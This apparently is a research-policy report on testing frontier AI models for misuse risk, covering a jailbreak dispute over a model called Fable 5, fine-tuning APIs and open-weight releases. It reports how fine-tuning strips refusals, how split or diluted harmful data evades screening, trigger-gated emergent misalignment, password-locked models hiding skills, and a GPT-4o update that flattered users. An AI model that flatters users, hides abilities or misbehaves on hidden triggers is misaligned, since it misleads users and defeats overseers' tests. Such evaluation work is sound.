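
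Anthropic published more detail on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

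This argument is about marginal risk, and on the published evidence it is stronger than the claim about full hacking abilities. Anthropic named the models and tasks, while that claim came without comparable detail. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back.

The Center for AI Safety made the best argument for the government's side. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for the public, so if people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the public would have a model that its maker considered unsafe. That would be a good reason to withdraw Fable 5 if somebody had found a universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak that exposes only what Haiku 4.5 can already do doesn't give the public Mythos 5's capabilities.

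Anthropic also warned that governments would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if they recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. UK AISI's record supports this, because by December 2025 the institute had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A government that tolerated none would have had to withdraw all of them.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal, with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions, and it lets users of the successor model, Fable 5.1, search source code for vulnerabilities.

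Kahn (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government was now running a licensing system for frontier models while denying it, and that officials were apparently inventing the rules as they went. S&P Global reported that a Commerce Department official at a congressional hearing in July would neither confirm nor deny a press report about Jassy's role.

### What tests could have shown beforehand

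UK AISI had already found something similar in tests before the launch, when it got Fable 5 to answer offensive cybersecurity questions within hours. The subjects included finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic published this in the system card on 9 June, the day it released the model. Officials who had read the card would have known that skilled people could get Fable 5 to give some forbidden answers.

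They couldn't learn from the card whether those answers mattered, because UK AISI's statement doesn't compare them with what other public models would give. In any safeguard test, when testers get a harmful answer, they could give the same task to the best models already available and record which of them can do it. Anthropic checked Amazon's finding against GPT-5.5 on the day of the order, so at least a first comparison need not take long. If someone had made this comparison for the British findings before the launch, officials would have had a baseline for judging Amazon's.

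More time would also have helped, because when the model went on sale the British institute had only interim results and was still working on an attack that might complete whole hacking tasks. But no amount of testing could have shown that Fable 5 had no jailbreaks left. The company and the government needed to agree in advance on how serious a jailbreak would have to be before anyone withdrew the model, but they had not done so.

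### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

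- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the company can't fix the weakness soon.

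Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw when no other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects it.

The scale also suits Anthropic's filters, which deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get only these requests past a filter. A tester who counted every bypass as a failure would make a cautious company look worse than one that had never blocked those requests. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak was of this minor type and would probably be a CJS-0. On the administration's account, it would score high on at least the first two points. The scale can't settle which account is right, but it gives both sides something they can test, namely whether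 people can already do the same things with other tools.

One drawback is that a company's score depends on what its competitors have released. If another firm publishes a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models get lower severity scores, even though the harm an attacker could do has not fallen. The companies drafting the scale also have a conflict of interest, because they will want low scores for their own products. A body such as CAISI or UK AISI could do the scoring, but a government would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model away from its users.

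## What changes when customers can fine-tune the model through an API?

A chatbot test examines one set of weights, but a fine-tuning API lets each customer create another set, which may answer requests that the original model refused. These new versions don't exist before the API launches, so nobody can test them in advance. Testers therefore have to examine the fine-tuning service as well as the original model.

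### From upload to use

The customer first uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least 10 examples, and 50 good ones are a sensible start.

The company then screens the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from the GPT-4o period, describes how Microsoft does this for the OpenAI models on its cloud service. An automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails. The customer pays nothing and receives a message naming the categories.

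If the file passes, training starts. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so one job can produce three slightly different models, all of which the customer can use.

OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and "illicit" advice (its example is how to shoplift). No category is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, though the one for illicit advice might cover some of both. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and keeps only the verdict. Both checks look for forbidden answers but don't measure whether the training has made the model better at a dangerous task.

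A model that passes is private to the customer, but the customer may build it into an app with thousands of users or train it further. The company can keep monitoring requests. In November, Google introduced a label that lets a business attach an anonymous ID to each of its users' requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then trace a violation to one user and avoid acting against the whole business.

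The screening also stops honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean file as unsafe without a clear explanation. Another said a dataset could pass one month and fail the next. If that's right, testers need to record the date of every upload, just as they would record a chatbot's filter settings.

### Training on examples and training by reinforcement

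When a customer fine-tunes a model on example answers, the company can read those answers before training starts. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of answers. The company can screen the prompts and the rule, but it can't see what behaviour the rule will produce until training is under way.

The two methods also suit different misusers. Training on examples requires correct answers for the model to copy, and a person who doesn't know how to do something dangerous will struggle to write them. A stronger model might supply them; OpenAI's guide describes training a small model on a larger one's answers. Reinforcement requires only a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Microsoft recommends it for subjects with clear right and wrong answers, where the model already has some competence and lucky guesses are rare.

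Hacking fits that description fairly well, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice target worked. Biology mostly doesn't, since checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. I therefore expect reinforcement fine-tuning to matter more in cyber tests than in biology tests, but no public experiment on a hosted frontier model seems to have compared the two.

 Google also lets customers combine the methods, training on examples first and by reinforcement afterwards, so testers should try the combination too.

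### Who offers fine-tuning in December 2026

| Company | Training on examples | Training by reinforcement | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | None | Recent users, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite (beta) | Cloud customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, some open-weight models | GPT-5; o4-mini as of April | Cloud customers, with restrictions on GPT-5 |
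| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon (2024) | None announced | Amazon's cloud customers |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service has nearly closed. Customers could use reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, according to a post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, and OpenAI scheduled that model's retirement for 23 October. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to retire on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who starts a job on the last possible day will have about a week to use the tuned model, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its published timeline.

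Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. It made training on examples generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. It also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but by 23 November it had not announced fine-tuning for any of them.

Microsoft's list comes from an older guide and may have changed. In May, Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 at "gated GA", which presumably means the service is finished but customers need approval to use it. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning for the company's fastest and cheapest model at the time. Nothing public suggests customers can tune its Fable models.

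Customers can't fine-tune the most capable public models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through an openly available service. That limits the danger for now, although a less capable model can improve a good deal at a narrow task it is trained on.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after training, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Training on ordinary instructions and answers raised the share of harmful responses from about 5% to about 30%. Training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised it to nearly 90%.

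Current screening would probably reject those ten examples. The ordinary examples contain nothing it would flag, so the company would have to test the fine-tuned model to catch the damage. A likely explanation is that the ordinary data consisted almost entirely of helpful answers, and training on them weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

The problem isn't confined to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies, some done through fine-tuning APIs, in which training on harmless or harmful data brought out dangerous behaviour. It concludes that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

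In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code containing a security flaw, with no warning. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions, so 20% isn't an estimate for ordinary conversation.

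The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So the context of an answer can matter as much as its content, which makes screening harder. In another version of the experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

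The models trained on flawed code still refused most plainly harmful requests. A standard refusal test would have missed much of the change, so testers should also ask open-ended questions.

Later work found the effect with other kinds of data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained small open-weight models on narrow sets of bad advice, including medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning was also enough to cause misalignment, and that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. A company that hosts a fine-tuned model could do this retraining itself if it knew the model was misaligned.

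Screening has a more basic weakness, which is that a filter that judges training examples one at a time can't reliably stop an attack in which every example is harmless on its own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), several of them from UK AISI, used training files of this kind to attack OpenAI's service. They report in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that the tuned models still answered harmful multiple-choice questions.

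*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that, in small models, adding clean data to poisoned data can make the harm worse.

There is less evidence about dangerous ability, because most of these experiments measured whether a model gave a harmful answer, and few checked whether the answer would have worked. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the question indirectly in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skill back without the password. This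 is a good reason to measure ability after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a customer could teach a hosted model a dangerous skill it never had.

### A test plan

Testers should compare three groups of models, using the same questions and tasks for each.

| Version tested | What testers learn | Possible response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | The starting level of refusals and ability | Fix the served model first |
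| Versions tuned on harmless data | Whether ordinary customers weaken safeguards by accident | Add examples of refusals to every job, or strengthen the filters |
| Versions tuned on data a misuser might submit | Whether such data gets through, and what it adds | Improve screening, limit the service to vetted customers, or keep it closed |

For the harmless group, testers should use the kinds of data that customers upload, such as support conversations, translations and company code. If testers tune one version of the model on each of 20 randomly chosen datasets and none loses its refusals, the true share of datasets that remove refusals could still be as high as 14%, by the same arithmetic as for jailbreak attempts. Getting that limit below 5% takes about 60 datasets, and asking each model more questions would not lower it.

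Testers should keep the company's screening on for the misuse group, because a real misuser would face it. They should record how many files it rejects, whether the check on the finished model catches the rest, and whether anyone at the company notices the account. Even if screening stops 95% of harmful files, someone who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent. Banning the account after the third rejection would reduce that chance more than raising the rejection rate to 96%.

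Every version then needs a refusal test with the company's filters running and, if possible, without them. It also needs a test of dangerous ability, using tasks that testers have kept out of the training data. The AI Security Institute keeps its training and test tasks separate because a model that has trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is.

Comparing the tuned and untuned models can separate lost refusals from added skill, which need different fixes. Suppose the untuned model refuses 30 of 50 hacking tasks and solves 12 of the other 20, while a tuned version refuses none and solves 25. Some of the increase may come from attempting more tasks. Testers can check this by scoring the tuned version on only the 20 tasks that the untuned model attempted. If it also solves 12 of those 20, it has probably lost its refusals without gaining much skill. If it solves 18, the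 training has made it better at hacking.

### What the company can still do

Besides rejecting training data and shutting down fine-tuned models, a company that keeps the weights can test versions that customers are already using. If researchers discover a new attack in March, the company can test every fine-tuned model it hosts in April and switch off the ones that fail. It can also trace a harmful model to the account that made it.

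Casper and colleagues give an example of the control a developer keeps over a model it serves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

These powers are useful only if the company keeps enough information to act on. Microsoft says its safety evaluation doesn't store the training data, which protects customers' privacy but may make it harder to investigate a harmful model later. The company can still test the model, but if the harm depends on a hidden trigger, it might try thousands of prompts and find nothing.

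### Whether government testers get the service before launch

No government tester is publicly known to have had access to a company's fine-tuning service before customers did. The AI Security Institute lists fine-tuning among its methods for bringing out a model's abilities, but doesn't say whether any company gave it early access to such a service. The attack by Davies, Winsor and colleagues used a service that was already open to the public. Testers may still have had early access under confidential agreements.

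Companies could have several reasons to refuse. The simplest is that the tuning service may not exist yet when testers examine a new model, since building one takes engineers away from the launch. But testers only need the service before customers can start tuning, which may be weeks after the chatbot opens. Gemini 3.8 Flash was already the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding security flaws, by 13 October, at least five weeks before Google opened the model to tuning. A government body could have used those weeks for testing.

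Cost is a weaker reason, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training and a government can pay for its own jobs. A company may have a stronger case if it would have to set up special hardware for a handful of testers, but it will need most of that equipment anyway if it plans to sell fine-tuning.

Companies may also worry about leaks, because fine-tuning a model can reveal more about it than asking it ordinary questions. This is a serious objection to giving testers deeper access than customers will have, but a much weaker one when testers ask for the same service that thousands of customers are about to get.

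The tests may well create dangerous models, but these models stay on the company's computers, where the company can restrict who uses them and delete them when the work is finished. If the company doesn't trust those controls with a few government testers, it has good reason not to open the service to the public.

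## What should be tested before a model's weights are published?

A company that hosts fine-tuning can reject a customer's data or switch off a tuned model, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights, because it no longer sees or controls the copies. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Other people can also make a published model more capable. A model that is mediocre at hacking in March may improve in June, when someone trains it on hacking exercises, and again in September, when someone else connects it to better tools. Testers therefore need to estimate the worst case after modification. In the earlier notation this is W(open weights, b), the highest score anyone could reach with budget b, starting from the published file.

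Developers of open models, including Google and Meta, have tended to report refusal rates, which are a poor guide to that worst case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the version the company releases, whereas a determined attacker would alter the model before using it.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst case

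OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at the company took a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

The gpt-oss study assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Few criminals have that budget, so the study comes closer to a true worst case than most safety tests do.

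The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After this training, it refused almost none of them and still answered graduate-level science questions about as well as before.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning while it used a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raised scores on biology tests. The training questions came from public datasets and OpenAI's own collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

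They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which stood in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a served model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Task | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
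|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in an unpublished procedure | Lower | Clearly higher |
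| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Answer questions on pathogens, virology and laboratory methods | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The Gryphon result shows why testers need to remove refusals. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model scored below the experts' 54%.

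The evaluation organisation METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, noted that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which the model had not beaten the expert baseline. Whether to class the model as High therefore depended heavily on one test, and METR asked for more checks on that test. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR thought the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

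Training the model to hack changed its performance much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or server to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, standard intrusion software and a browser that blocked sites with solutions. On professional-level challenges excluded from training, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where none of them, including o3, completed any task without hints.

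Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Browsing helped with a task only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed because of general mistakes, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

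An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would get someone, the researchers fitted this curve to the model's results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much the attempts differ. The attempts are independent when α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt adds less. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws at home could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th.

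OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision. Even after retraining, the model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that publication would add at most a little to the biological ability of the models people could already download.

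The researchers did not retrain gpt-oss's open rivals. With the same retraining, those models would probably have scored higher, making gpt-oss's contribution even smaller. The estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case, however, is more likely to be too low, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and none of the hacking exercises involved unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also didn't try further training on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

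### What two more months of training did for GLM

Two newer models suggest that further training can improve hacking ability far more than it did with gpt-oss. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, so every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai said this ability had grown faster than the company expected.

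Testing GLM-5.2 in June, even with its refusals removed, would have revealed less than half of the hacking ability that further training could get from the same base. An outsider would have found that training harder than Z.ai did, because Z.ai had its own training data, staff and computers. But the method was publicly known. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, which is roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai may have gained more because GLM-5.2 was better at long tasks to begin with, or because Z.ai had more and better exercises. In either case, OpenAI's small gain should not reassure anyone about a different model.

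GLM-5.3 can also be used to attack real software. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

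Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes him, suggests that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing weaker results from another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. But later results for Kimi K3's successor make his concern look more reasonable.

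### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the number of months since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model. Epoch AI has published several estimates. UK AISI estimated the gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI estimated the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newest evidence, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is that the hacking gap has stayed about the same since July, while the best open models have become better at hacking.

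| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Broadly unchanged since July |

The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show a trend. In all of them, though, a closed model's abilities appear in downloadable models within months. If a closed model does something alarming in June, testers should expect an open one to do it by the following winter.

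That is about what happened with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected customers in June 2026. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. When AISI tested the two models, they did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither could complete a fourth network, which was the hardest. Since November, anyone has been able to download a model that does about as well on the other three networks as the one Anthropic restricted to vetted customers in June.

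Moonshot deliberately removed hacking-related data from parts of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a comparable version without this restriction. The higher score is more useful for a worst-case estimate, since someone with enough skill and data could try to add the missing training. By testing both versions, Moonshot in effect ran part of a malicious fine-tuning test on its own model.

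### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers do not have to show their models to the US government before release. CAISI usually downloads the weights once they are public and runs the model on its own cloud servers. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

| Model | When tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
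| Several DeepSeek models | By September 2025 | CAISI found them behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | CAISI rated it the best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | Overall level with a US model six months older; in hacking, with one four months older |
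| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best US models |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detail. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and awards points for each stage of a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, GPT-5.5 41%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 also solved 39% of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI tested the American models with their filters switched off, so the scores compare ability rather than safeguards.

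GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the answer would let somebody do. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a published jailbreak. But it never refused to work on attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state a criminal purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

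CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place. It acknowledges that its safeguard results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For hacking, this probably made little difference, because the model went along with the practical tasks anyway. But it declined some of the sensitive biology questions, and CAISI graded the answers it did give for compliance and detail without checking whether they were correct. So it is unclear how much a GLM-5.2 retrained not to refuse could help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

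Testing altered versions doesn't have to be difficult, because people share them online. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point included two models without guardrails in a test of 27, alongside the standard versions. CAISI could go further and retrain a Chinese model itself without the developer's permission, because it has the weights.

Kimi K3 was an exception because it was tested before its weights were due to be published. Moonshot made the model available as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they reported no results for a retrained version.

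The institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Even one success in ten attempts is a concern, because an attacker can try again. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. However, the simulated network had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route in that its builders had deliberately included, so a well-defended company would be much harder to attack.

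### Should testers count only the added risk?

OpenAI weighed marginal risk heavily when it judged gpt-oss. This makes sense if an equally capable model is already public, because blocking another would protect hardly anyone and deprive people of its benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company. Researchers can study and alter the weights in ways an API doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. They also think keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power in a few companies.

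However, each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose testers agree that a score of 50 on some set of hacking tasks would make a model seriously dangerous, and the best published model scores 35. If they allow any release that adds no more than d points to the best score so far, then after n releases the score can be as high as:

35 + n × d

With d = 4, the fourth release takes the score to 51. Every release followed the rule, but the public now has a model that the testers consider dangerous. These numbers are invented, but Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level without any clear jump.

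Measurement error makes these steps even easier to miss. On a test with 100 independent tasks, a score near 35% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 7. A tester might need to see a difference of about 13 points before ruling out chance. Giving both models the same tasks helps, but often not enough to detect a 4-point difference. The developer in the example could therefore truthfully report "no significant increase" for every release compared with the one before.

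In practice, the steps have been larger and faster. In June, GLM-5.2 got a third of the way through The Last Ones. Kimi K3 got just over halfway in July, and by November people could download a model that performed comparably to Mythos 5 on some newer networks. Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model with almost any level of hacking ability and still meet this aim, as long as a closed model had reached that level first.

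Testers could guard against this drift by comparing each new model with both the latest open model and a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on 1 January 2025. They could also agree on an absolute limit that no developer should be the first to cross. Once a developer has crossed it, added risk becomes the more relevant measure again, because nobody can withdraw the model that crossed it.

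A limit of this kind has its own problems. A company in a country that ignores the limit could cross it first, and everyone else could then follow. Companies might even wait for a rival to cross it. A second dangerous model could also do further harm, because it may run on cheaper hardware, be easier to retrain, or make fewer mistakes. A criminal might care more about any of these than about a few points on a test.

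Testers should also be careful about using closed models as the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, reasoning that attackers can jailbreak closed models. But a company can fix a jailbreak or retire a closed model, which makes the ability harder to reach. If a government approves an open release because people can currently jailbreak a closed model, the ability will remain available in the open weights even after the company fixes or retires the closed one.

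### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

All of this would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survive retraining. They have tried training finished models to resist it or to forget dangerous knowledge. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many fail within dozens. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of examples.) The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

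A more promising approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), several of them from UK AISI, tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They then fine-tuned the models on that kind of text, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as with earlier methods, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

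The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. A larger weakness is that the model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A tester who measured only what the model learned in training would miss this, so the test should include web access or a folder of relevant documents.

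Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After both models had the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the remaining data was apparently enough to reach that level.

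Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a narrow topic or examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language. Hacking is a harder case because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it. Consistent with this, when Moonshot left hacking data out of parts of the training but kept ordinary programming tasks, its model's score on the company's hacking test fell by less than ten points.

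Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The training text may be harder to get, because 300 million tokens is roughly two thousand books, and few people have that much text on biological threats. Researchers don't yet know how much this would slow an attacker down, so a durability test should report how much data and expertise an attack needs, as well as how many steps.

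### What to test, and what tests can't yet show

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers should at least:

- remove the refusals and measure what the model can do without them
- give it a browser, a command line and good agent software
- train it for each dangerous field, with a budget they have set in advance
- give the best published models the same treatment, so that the comparison is fair
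- report how the score changed during training, as well as where it finished

A score that is still climbing when the budget runs out is clearly too low an estimate of what the model can do. If the score levels off halfway through, testers have somewhat better evidence that they are near the limit for that method, though another method might go further.

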